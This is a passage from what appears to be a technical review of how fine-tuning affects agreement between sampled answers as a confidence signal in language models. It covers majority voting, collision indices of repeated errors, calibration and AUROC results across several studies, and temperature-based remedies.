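| Small or mid-sized | GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 67% | 43% | 29% |
| Direct or step by step | GPT-4.1-mini, direct | 59% | 39% | 23% |
| | GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | 59% | 28% | 17% |
| Mid-sized or large | GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | 22% |
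| | GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 37% |

In the last comparison, GPT-4.1's majority answers were slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1-mini's (48% correct versus 52%), but its samples had high agreement much more often. About 70% of GPT-4.1's errors had an agreement rate of at least 0.8, compared with a little under half of GPT-4.1-mini's. Prompting GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step made its high-agreement results more accurate but left their share at 59%, so a model can gain accuracy without its samples becoming more alike.

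The same errors also recurred across contributors who used different prompts. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every contributor on 28% of the GPQA questions, and for at least one contributor on 50%. "Confidently wrong" means an agreement rate of at least 0.8 with at most 30% of the samples correct.

Ding's contributors were students in one graduate course and may have shared code. Nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the last comparison with fixed versions, one prompt and 20 samples for each of 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had the higher mean agreement (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right on 48% of questions. The repeat was too small to settle whether agreement was also worse at ranking GPT-4.1's answers than the other model's.

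In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which Ding also used. He compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote over 64 samples per question, drawn at temperature 0.7. The vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

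Those percentages don't measure how often samples repeat the same error, because voting can hurt whenever the most likely answer is wrong, even if the samples disagree a lot. Bahuguna's breakdown by agreement rate is more useful for studying repeated errors.

| Agreement over 64 samples | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Majority right | Llama-3-8B: questions | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
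| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

The bottom row contains 28 wrong answers for Qwen and 25 for Llama, about a fifth of each model's errors, so most of their mistakes on GPQA were scattered, unlike GPT-4.1's. Agreement was still a poor guide to correctness. It helped for Qwen only in the highest band, where the majority answer was right about half the time, and it did not help for Llama at all.

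Llama was 1.8 percentage points less accurate in its highest band than in its lowest. Bahuguna treats this as a puzzle, but the highest band had only 35 questions, so the sampling error is several times larger than the gap. Llama's single-sample accuracy was also barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little knowledge that agreement could reflect.

He also tested a rule that takes the majority of eight samples if at least 75% of them agree and otherwise votes over 64. It matched the accuracy of always using 64 samples while using about 30–40% fewer. It was unlikely to be more accurate, because when eight samples agree that strongly, a vote over 64 will nearly always return the same answer.

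Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen option letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next most likely letter. Bahuguna infers that the trace determines the answer before the model writes the letter. If so, samples disagree because their traces differ, and they repeat an error when different traces lead to the same wrong answer. He measured this in only one model and did not observe where in a trace the answer becomes fixed.

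High agreement on errors also occurs in much more accurate models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, and they answered about nine in ten correctly. Bahuguna reports that 60% of the models' errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8. That score compares answers to reworded versions of a question, not repeated samples of one prompt, so it isn't an agreement rate as defined here.

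### The same weights with reasoning on and off

The models in these comparisons differ in size, training data and training method all at once. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided that problem by comparing models with themselves. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing the weights. The models averaged 6,324 tokens per problem with the mode on and 1,405 with it off, so they wrote some working either way.

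Althoubi tested the 8-billion and 32-billion versions on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6. Three benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) have open-ended mathematics problems, and the other two (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro) have questions with ten options each.

To measure how often wrong answers match, he used a collision index. If n of the samples for a problem are wrong, and n(a) of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

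C = Σ n(a) · (n(a) − 1) / (n · (n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers a

C is the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random from those n, give the same answer. With six wrong samples, C is 1 if they all match, (12 + 2)/30 = 0.47 if they split four to two, and 0 if they all differ. Althoubi averages C over problems with at least two wrong samples.

For each mode, the middle column below uses every problem with at least two wrong samples. Reasoning mode makes fewer errors, so it has fewer of these problems, and they tend to be harder. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model had 25 with reasoning on and 117 with it off. The last column therefore uses only problems with at least two wrong samples in each mode.

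| Benchmark | Model size | C, reasoning off → on | C on shared problems, off → on (number of problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.46 (21) |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 → 0.49 | 0.30 → 0.45 (19) |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.13 → 0.26 (28) |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.10 → 0.19 (28) |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.27 (12) |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 → 0.59 | too few problems (7) |
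| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.77 (94) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.65 → 0.75 (77) |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.62 → 0.74 (60) |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.77 (47) |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133, and in all nine comparisons on shared problems, by a median of 0.124. If reasoning had no effect, ten increases out of ten would have a probability of about 0.001, assuming the comparisons were independent. But the comparisons came from only two models, and Althoubi relies more on both models showing an increase on every benchmark. Only six of the ten increases, and four of the nine on shared problems, have 95% intervals that exclude zero.

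If the most common wrong answer makes up a share s of the wrong samples, the expected index lies between s² and s. On GPQA, the most common wrong answer therefore made up, on average, roughly 65–81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong samples with reasoning off and 77–88% with it on.

But the collision index can be high even when few samples agree on a wrong answer. If six of eight samples are right and the other two give the same wrong answer, the index is 1, but a majority vote returns the right answer with an agreement rate of 0.75. The index measures how much the wrong samples agree with each other, regardless of how many there are. Althoubi counted the problems on which all eight samples were wrong, but he withdrew that result because it depends on the model's accuracy.

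He also reports that the 8-billion-parameter model produced 339 different answers on MATH-500 with reasoning on and 522 with it off. This is weaker evidence, because a more accurate model produces fewer different answers even if its errors are as scattered as before.

### Fewer questions for a vote to decide

Reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which scattered errors could help. A majority vote succeeds whenever most samples are right, but when only a few are right, it succeeds only if the wrong answers are spread thinly enough. Althoubi calls the problems with at most three right samples out of eight the "danger zone". Averaged over the ten comparisons, the danger zone contained 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The reduction was largest on the mathematics competitions and smallest on GPQA, where the 8-billion-parameter model's share fell only from 47.0%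 to 33.9%.

This is largely another way of saying that reasoning mode is more accurate. The danger zone also includes problems with no right samples, which no vote can get right. The remaining problems are those where the scatter of errors matters, and reasoning models had fewer of these too, although here the comparison is between different models. The four reasoning models in the study each had 47 to 107 of them, out of 1,171 problems, and the four others each had 121 to 154.

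Within that smaller set, the right answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This is consistent with the reasoning models' errors being more concentrated, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Across all of MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors for both groups, and Althoubi concludes that the two effects of reasoning roughly cancel out. On the other four benchmarks, however, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others', so the balance depends on the problems. Weighting the votes by confidence did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of his attempts.

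Agreement predicted correctness somewhat less well overall with reasoning mode on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks combined. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell by a similar or smaller amount. The effect varied a lot between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model size | Increase in C | AUROC of agreement, off → on |
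|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.12 | 0.735 → 0.742 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.14 | 0.772 → 0.773 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.15 | 0.852 → 0.723 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.18 | 0.868 → 0.771 |

The collision index rose by similar amounts on the two benchmarks, but the AUROC fell only on MMLU-Pro. Wrong answers can therefore match more often without making agreement a worse confidence signal. The two modes also fail on different questions, so part of any change in AUROC may come from the mix of errors, as Ashukha and colleagues warned about comparisons between models.

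Althoubi attributes the failure of agreement as a confidence signal in Bahuguna's experiment to concentrated errors. This can't be the full explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models has a reasoning mode.

### Possible causes

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases the model picked up in supervised training, but they leave the cause open. Some evidence fits the first explanation. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues found that semantic entropy did far worse than a classifier on the model's internal activations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions, but about as well on ordinary questions. Their classifiers read answers that the researchers supplied, not ones the models wrote. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language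 Models* (2026), all three extra samples repeated the error for four of a DeepSeek model's nine wrong answers to trivia questions and for two of Claude Sonnet's eight. One of the repeated errors was a false claim about the origin of the ambulance. These counts are too small to give a rate.

If misconceptions in shared training data were the main cause, different models should often repeat the same errors. The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions, about twice the rate expected by chance. The two measures differ because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, each with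 only three wrong options, whereas Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama got right.

The answer format also affects agreement. With four options, there are only three wrong answers to choose from, and some of the agreement may reflect the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across all the orders on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Both models chose option D less often than the others, regardless of its content. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, Ding found that wrong answers were often scattered. Althoubi's collision index was also much lower on AIME than on GPQA. He compared the two modes using the same weights and questions, so a simple preference for certain positions is unlikely to explain the increase.

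Some repeated errors may come from flawed questions or answer keys. Ding found a few GPQA questions that seemed ambiguous or seemed to have the wrong answer in the key. On one of them, four models from two companies all gave the same answer, which differed from the key. A better model may answer such a question correctly in every sample and still count as confidently wrong. This would inflate the rate of repeated errors most for the strongest models, and may explain a little of the concentration that Althoubi found with reasoning on.

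Training is another possible cause. Ding suggests that fine-tuning on human preferences may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but he didn't test this. He compared different finished models, as did Tan and colleagues, who compared models of different sizes. Bahuguna sampled two models that were already instruction-tuned. Althoubi changed no weights, so his result shows that wrong answers can become more concentrated without further training. Qwen's developers trained both modes into the same weights and may have trained each differently, but the experiment can't show which part of that training, if any, caused the difference.

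None of these experiments used RFT, and a high rate of repeated errors after RFT would not by itself show that RFT caused them. The model may have repeated the same errors before training, and RFT can do little about those. To show that training on correct samples creates repeated errors, researchers would have to sample the same model before and after RFT, on new questions and at the same temperature, and find that wrong answers that used to vary had become the same.

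## Confidence signals measured before and after fine-tuning

To measure how training changes a confidence score, researchers have to compute it on the same questions before and after. Most of the experiments below do this for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and several use a score other than agreement. One trains models on their own correct solutions and measures agreement both times.

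### Why a base model's agreement matches its accuracy

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether the agreement rate is calibrated in base models, which have had only pre-training. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence score.

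Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so there is no obvious reason for its agreement to be calibrated. Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss. Take all the questions on which a model gives its modal answer probability c, and let a be the share of them on which that answer is right. Now multiply the probability of every response that gives the modal answer by e^τ, and rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. The average loss changes by

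log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

At τ = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a, so if confidence and accuracy differ, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best adjustment lowers confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, chosen separately for each confidence level, can lower its loss.

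The next step is to assume that pre-training leaves no easily learned improvement unused. The paper offers partial theoretical support for this but no proof.

To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, a model has to change its probabilities from the first token on. This adjustment is easy to learn if the model can already predict, at each point in a response, how likely the finished response is to give the modal answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment then takes only a small extra computation. They conclude that a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict its own answer distribution from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

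More than 650 evaluations covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every case. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the explanation. For five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights fixed, to predict the model's answer directly from a GSM8K question. Agreement between the model's sampled answers was well calibrated when the adapter could closely reproduce the model's answer distribution. In other cases the adapter could not do this, mostly because the model reasoned step by step before answering, and the calibration error was larger.

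### Instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning

The theory applies only to models trained by minimising cross-entropy on data like the test questions, which includes ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It does not cover reinforcement learning or DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because the agreement between their sampled answers was higher than their accuracy.

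To separate the stages of training, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after supervised instruction tuning, and a version further trained with DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the theory, since cross-entropy penalises inaccurate probabilities and the DPO loss does not do so in the same way. But the comparison covers only one model family, and the supervised stage used example responses to instructions, not correct answers sampled from the model itself.

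By contrast, base models that wrote out their working on mathematics problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the 50 samples gave it. Nakkiran and colleagues expected poor calibration here, because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working it out. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder mathematics set.

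All of these results concern calibration, not ranking.

### What the theory implies for correct-only data

RFT minimises cross-entropy too, but the theory predicts calibrated agreement only for questions distributed as in the training data, and the RFT filter changes that distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues did not study filtered data, so what follows extends their argument.

Suppose a base model is calibrated for every answer it gives. Among questions with the same answer distribution p, answer a is then the right one on a share p(a) of them. On those questions, the model produces a with probability p(a), and the filter keeps every such sample. Answer a therefore makes up a share of the kept data proportional to p(a) × p(a). If fine-tuning can change only how confident the model is, and not which questions it can tell apart, the loss is lowest at

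p′(a) = p(a)² / Σ p(b)²

This is the sharpening formula with β = 2, which raised a confidence of 0.9 to 0.988 in the earlier example. If the developer samples the new model and filters again, the share of kept samples with answer a is proportional to p(a) × p(a)², so the exponent grows by 1 with each round. The table applies the rule to questions with two possible answers.

| Accuracy of the modal answer, and confidence before training | Confidence after one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
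|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy stays at the values in the left-hand column, so calibration worsens with every round. The rows keep the same order, so ranking can get worse only through saturation. As in the earlier case, a limit on samples per question or a real gain in skill would weaken the effect.

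RFT can improve the calibration of a model that starts out underconfident, even though it can damage that of a calibrated one. RFT trains on reasoning traces, and base models that reason through mathematics problems tend to be underconfident. If the modal answer is right on 95% of questions but has a probability of only 0.7, the odds that it is correct are 19 to 1 and the odds of sampling it are 2.33 to 1. After one round of filtering, the kept data favour that answer by the product of these odds, about 44 to 1, so the best-fitting confidence is 0.98. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.25 to 0.03.

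### Agreement before and after training on correct solutions

*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a new training method, but it uses STaR as a baseline and reports how agreement behaves in each model before and after STaR. The researchers trained three Llama-3 models and three Qwen-3 models for three rounds on MATH problems. In each round, the model sampled several solutions per problem, and the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune it on those that reached the right answer. Each round continued from the previous round's model. This version of STaR is closer to repeated RFT than to the original, which used a single greedy answer.

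They then drew 30 samples at temperature 0.7 for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, and recorded the majority answer and its agreement rate. Each cell below gives the values before and after training.

| Model | One sample right | Vote of 30 right | AUROC of agreement | ECE of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 1.8% → 3.2% | 3.8% → 4.4% | 0.649 → 0.664 | 0.100 → 0.092 |
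| Llama-3-3B | 5.4% → 4.8% | 10.6% → 15.0% | 0.676 → 0.617 | 0.084 → 0.046 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8% → 10.4% | 23.6% → 21.6% | 0.718 → 0.739 | 0.047 → 0.053 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 29.6% → 37.2% | 39.6% → 48.8% | 0.707 → 0.752 | 0.118 → 0.117 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 36.6% → 41.8% | 54.6% → 54.6% | 0.767 → 0.771 | 0.057 → 0.123 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 40.8% → 47.8% | 58.0% → 57.8% | 0.746 → 0.785 | 0.077 → 0.101 |

Agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better after training in five of the six models. The ranking also improved in five models with ten samples and in all six with five samples. So the loss of discrimination expected from the sharpening example did not appear.

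The two larger Qwen models come closest to that example in other respects. Single-sample accuracy rose by five to seven points while the accuracy of the vote stayed the same, so the gain from voting shrank (from 17.2 points to 10.0 for Qwen-3-8B). Calibration error also rose, more than doubling for Qwen-3-4B. These changes would be expected if the models' samples had become more alike. However, AUROC held steady for Qwen-3-4B and rose for Qwen-3-8B, as the squaring argument predicts for ranking when 30 samples are enough to avoid most ties, though the paper doesn't report how many questions had unanimous answers.

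The combined measure of Traub and colleagues, calculated from the figures in the table, improves after fine-tuning for every model except Llama-3-8B, whose vote accuracy fell by two points. It improves for Llama-3-3B despite a lower AUROC because the vote became more accurate.

None of the changes in AUROC is clearly larger than chance. The paper gives no error bars, but with 500 problems, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.02 for the Qwen models and 0.07 for Llama-3-1B, which solved only about 20 problems. The three smallest gains are 0.02 or less, and the drop for Llama-3-3B is about as large as its uncertainty.

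Two details of the procedure also limit the result. Yeom and colleagues adjusted a penalty on repeated tokens during sampling to keep the samples varied. If the penalty's strength differed between the starting model and the trained one, that would have changed agreement directly. They also give the size of the MATH training set as 12,500 problems, the size of the whole dataset, including the test problems. This may be a slip, because accuracy with greedy decoding on the full test set changed by less than four points in either direction, and models trained on the test problems would probably have gained more.

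For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC of agreement fell between five and 30 samples both before STaR (from 0.747 to 0.718) and after it (from 0.790 to 0.739), and the trained model's AUROC stayed higher throughout. Five of the six starting models lost AUROC over the same range. Yeom and colleagues nevertheless describe the drop after STaR as a "reliability collapse". They suggest that training only on successful solutions makes a model's errors alike, so that wrong answers form a confident majority as samples accumulate.

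| Model | Change in AUROC from 5 to 30 samples, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | +0.171 | −0.023 |
| Llama-3-3B | −0.024 | −0.124 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.029 | −0.051 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | −0.025 | −0.012 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.020 | −0.046 |
| Qwen-3-8B | −0.017 | −0.012 |

Among the five models whose AUROC fell both before and after training, the decline was steeper after training in three and gentler in two. Drawing more samples from the same model doesn't change its answer distribution, so it can't make the model's errors more alike, but it can change which answer wins the vote. A larger vote turns some wrong answers into right ones with low agreement, which pull AUROC down. The paper doesn't report agreement on wrong answers separately, so its results don't show whether errors that varied before training became the same afterward.

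Calibration error with few samples is hard to interpret for weak models. With five samples, the agreement rate can't be lower than 0.2, so a model that is right 3% of the time has a calibration error of at least 0.17. Llama-3-1B's calibration error was 0.24 before training and 0.22 after. The comparison at 30 samples is less distorted because the lowest possible agreement rate is 0.03.

### The model's own verdict on its answers

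The main results in Yeom and colleagues' paper use another score. After the model has answered a question by greedy decoding, they ask it whether the answer is correct, and take

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This measures the model's judgement of one answer, without repeated samples. The table shows how STaR changed it on the MATH test set.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
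| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% → 3.5% | 0.525 → 0.491 | 0.841 → 0.838 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% → 7.4% | 0.555 → 0.562 | 0.376 → 0.382 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.544 → 0.570 | 0.496 → 0.494 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.408 → 0.430 | 0.101 → 0.124 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.676 → 0.765 | 0.093 → 0.273 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.727 → 0.710 | 0.196 → 0.179 |

In their abstract, Yeom and colleagues write that models trained this way "become overconfident and lose the ability to represent uncertainty". The table gives that claim little support. AUROC rose in four of the six models, calibration error rose in three and fell in three, and most of the changes are small. The Llama models had almost no ability to judge their answers before training, so training could not reduce it much. Llama-3-1B, for instance, assigned a high probability to "yes" for nearly every answer, although only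 about one in thirty was right.

Qwen-3-4B changed most. Its confidence scores became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration error nearly tripled. Temperature scaling, which stretches or shrinks all the scores by one factor fitted on separate questions, lowered the error to 0.154, still above the starting model's 0.093.

On GSM8K, where the researchers tested the same models without further training, the calibration error of Qwen-3-4B fell from 0.364 to 0.099. A general rise in confidence could explain both this result and the one on MATH. The starting model was right on 85% of GSM8K problems, so most of its calibration error there must have been underconfidence, and a rise would have brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. On MATH, where it was right only about 43% of the time, the same rise would have made it overconfident. Correct-only training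 can therefore look harmful or helpful to calibration on a single benchmark, depending on how hard the questions are.

In the other GSM8K comparisons, AUROC fell for the three Llama models and rose for the three Qwen models. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, AUROC fell for both 8-billion-parameter models, from 0.551 to 0.523 for Llama and from 0.622 to 0.577 for Qwen, while accuracy hardly changed. Over all fourteen comparisons, AUROC rose in seven and fell in seven.

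The self-judged score is also a poor substitute for agreement, because the two can move in opposite directions after the same training. For Qwen-3-8B on mathematics, the AUROC of the self-judged score fell from 0.727 to 0.710, while the AUROC of agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.785. Both changes are modest, and the test sets differ, since agreement was measured on only 500 of the problems.

### Instruction tuning and the probabilities of single answers

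Two studies compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. Neither measures agreement between sampled answers, but when a model answers directly with an option, the probability of its top option is close to the share of samples that would choose it.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three question sets. They measured choice entropy, which is the entropy of the option probabilities divided by its maximum. They also asked the models to state the probability that the chosen answer was right. The table gives their results on MMLU, a broad set of examination questions, before and after instruction tuning.

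| Model | Accuracy | Choice entropy | ECE of option probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.430 → 0.131 | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.680 → 0.328 | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.608 → 0.457 | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 |

Fine-tuning barely changed the accuracy of Qwen and Mistral, but both models put far more probability on one option afterward. Choice entropy fell in all nine comparisons across the three question sets, and the calibration error of the option probabilities rose in all nine. Stated confidence also rose in all nine, but its calibration error fell in six because several base models had stated confidences far below their accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the base Qwen model was right 85% of the time but stated an average confidence of 27%.

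Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations of its chosen answer and measured how much their wording overlapped. The explanations became more alike after instruction tuning in all nine comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, this held when the researchers kept only questions on which both versions chose the same answer and cut the explanations to equal length. Instruction tuning therefore made both answers and explanations less varied overall, but for Llama, choice entropy and the variety of explanations both fell on only 54.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions. On most of the rest, one fell while the other rose.

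*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. It measured expected calibration error (ECE) over all four options of each question, not just the chosen one. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 0.131. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.062 to 0.384 for the smallest Gemma.

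Each tuned model was run with and without its chat template, the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. The template added a further 0.027 to ECE on average. Most of the miscalibration was therefore in the trained weights, but a before-and-after comparison that also changes the prompt format will overstate the effect of training. The same applies to agreement between sampled answers, since the format can shift the answer distribution.

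Calibration was also worse after instruction tuning when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models directly how sure they were. This was true for every pair, whether they measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage or a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The result seems to contradict the six improvements Proskurina and colleagues found for stated confidence, but the difference probably comes from the questions. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option in turn, three of them wrong. A model that expresses high confidence in whatever it reads will do badly when asked about every option, but may do well when asked only about its own answer.

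### Agreement against other scores

Agreement could lose some accuracy as a confidence signal after fine-tuning and still be the best one available. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the probability of the greedy answer's text and with the model's own judgement of whether the answer was true. The model was PaLM, on which Wang and colleagues had tested majority voting. The paper measured agreement as the share of ten samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, that match the greedy answer, so it can be low even when the samples agree with each other.

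| Score | AUROC, Natural Questions | ECE, Natural Questions | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the greedy answer | 0.830 | 0.103 | 0.844 | 0.052 |
| Probability of the text | 0.843 | 0.141 | 0.826 | 0.205 |
| Self-judgement | 0.712 | 0.242 | 0.740 | 0.199 |

Natural Questions here means only the questions in that dataset that raters had marked as unambiguous. Agreement had the lowest calibration error on both sets, but for ranking it did about as well as the probability of the text, slightly worse on one set and slightly better on the other. Its advantage grew on ambiguous questions, which a model may understand in several ways. Cole and colleagues found sampling the most reliable approach with and without instruction tuning. They compared scores within each model, so agreement could score best both times even if it was less reliable after tuning than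 before. The same is true of Lyu and colleagues' comparison of agreement with output probability.

Comparisons of Brier scores before and after training need extra care, for a reason that Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, make precise. They argue that for many purposes a confidence score should match ρ, the chance that one sample is right, and not whether a particular sample happened to be right. They prove that the two tests differ by the variance of correctness across samples. For a question with success rate ρ and confidence score s, the expected Brier score against single samples is

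(s − ρ)² + ρ(1 − ρ)

Only the first term depends on how close s is to ρ. If s is off by 0.1 on a question where ρ is 0.5, the Brier score is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. If training then raises ρ to 0.95 and s is still off by 0.1, the Brier score falls to about 0.06, although s is no closer to ρ. It falls by the same amount if training lowers ρ to 0.05, so a question that the model has learned to get wrong also counts as an improvement.

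## Ways to make the signal informative again

Agreement can become worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones because of saturation or reordering, or because the errors that remain after training recur in every sample. A fix for one cause may not help with the others. Most of the methods below come from work on coverage or voting accuracy, and their developers didn't check whether agreement became a better guide to correctness. Among the methods that retrain the model, only two were tested for this, one by Yeom and colleagues and one by Yu, Niu and colleagues in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026).

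### More samples and higher temperatures

Drawing more samples needs no retraining and can break ties between questions. In the sharpening example, 100 samples per question brought AUROC to about 0.99. Results on real models are mixed. Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of short-answer factual questions, and the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.69 with eight samples to 0.74 with 32. In all six models that Yeom and colleagues trained with STaR, going from five samples to 30 gave better estimates of the answer probabilities and lowered the calibration error of agreement, but it also lowered AUROC.

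A higher sampling temperature flattens the distribution. Sampling at temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so if the answer is a single token and training raised the probabilities to the power β, a temperature of β exactly undoes the change. In the sharpening example, a temperature of 8 would lower the probability of the wrong modal answer from 0.962 back to 0.6 and raise AUROC with ten samples from 0.66 back to 0.82. The user would have to know β but wouldn't have to estimate any probabilities.

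This doesn't carry over to answers that follow a reasoning trace, because temperature acts on every token of the trace, and a few unlikely tokens can derail the reasoning. Dang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6 on their fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, and pass@k improved at the higher ones. At a temperature of 1.5, success rates on individual GSM8K problems also clustered less near 0 and 1, but the average error rate went back up. The researchers suspect that every decoding method designed to add variety also reduces accuracy. Min-p sampling, which combines a high temperature with a cut-off for very unlikely tokens, didn't avoid this trade-off.

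Raising the temperature too far also reduces coverage. *Don't Repeat Yourself* reports results at 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HumanEval+, a set of Python problems. Pass@100 was 85.1% at a temperature of 0.8, peaked at 91.0% at 2.6, and dropped steeply near 3.0.

The best temperature for a majority vote depends on the number of samples. Li and colleagues found that with enough samples for the vote to settle, its accuracy rose with temperature and often peaked near 1.0, even though single samples became less accurate. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower, because finding the most likely answer takes more samples when the answer distribution is flat.

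They therefore proposed adjusting the temperature separately for each question, using the gap between the shares of the top two answers.

1. Draw five samples at a preset temperature and compute the gap.
2. Lower the temperature by 0.1 if the gap is more than 0.05 below a threshold, and raise it by 0.1 if the gap is more than 0.05 above. Then draw samples until half the budget is spent.
3. Adjust the temperature once more by the same rule, spend the other half, and take a majority vote over all the samples.

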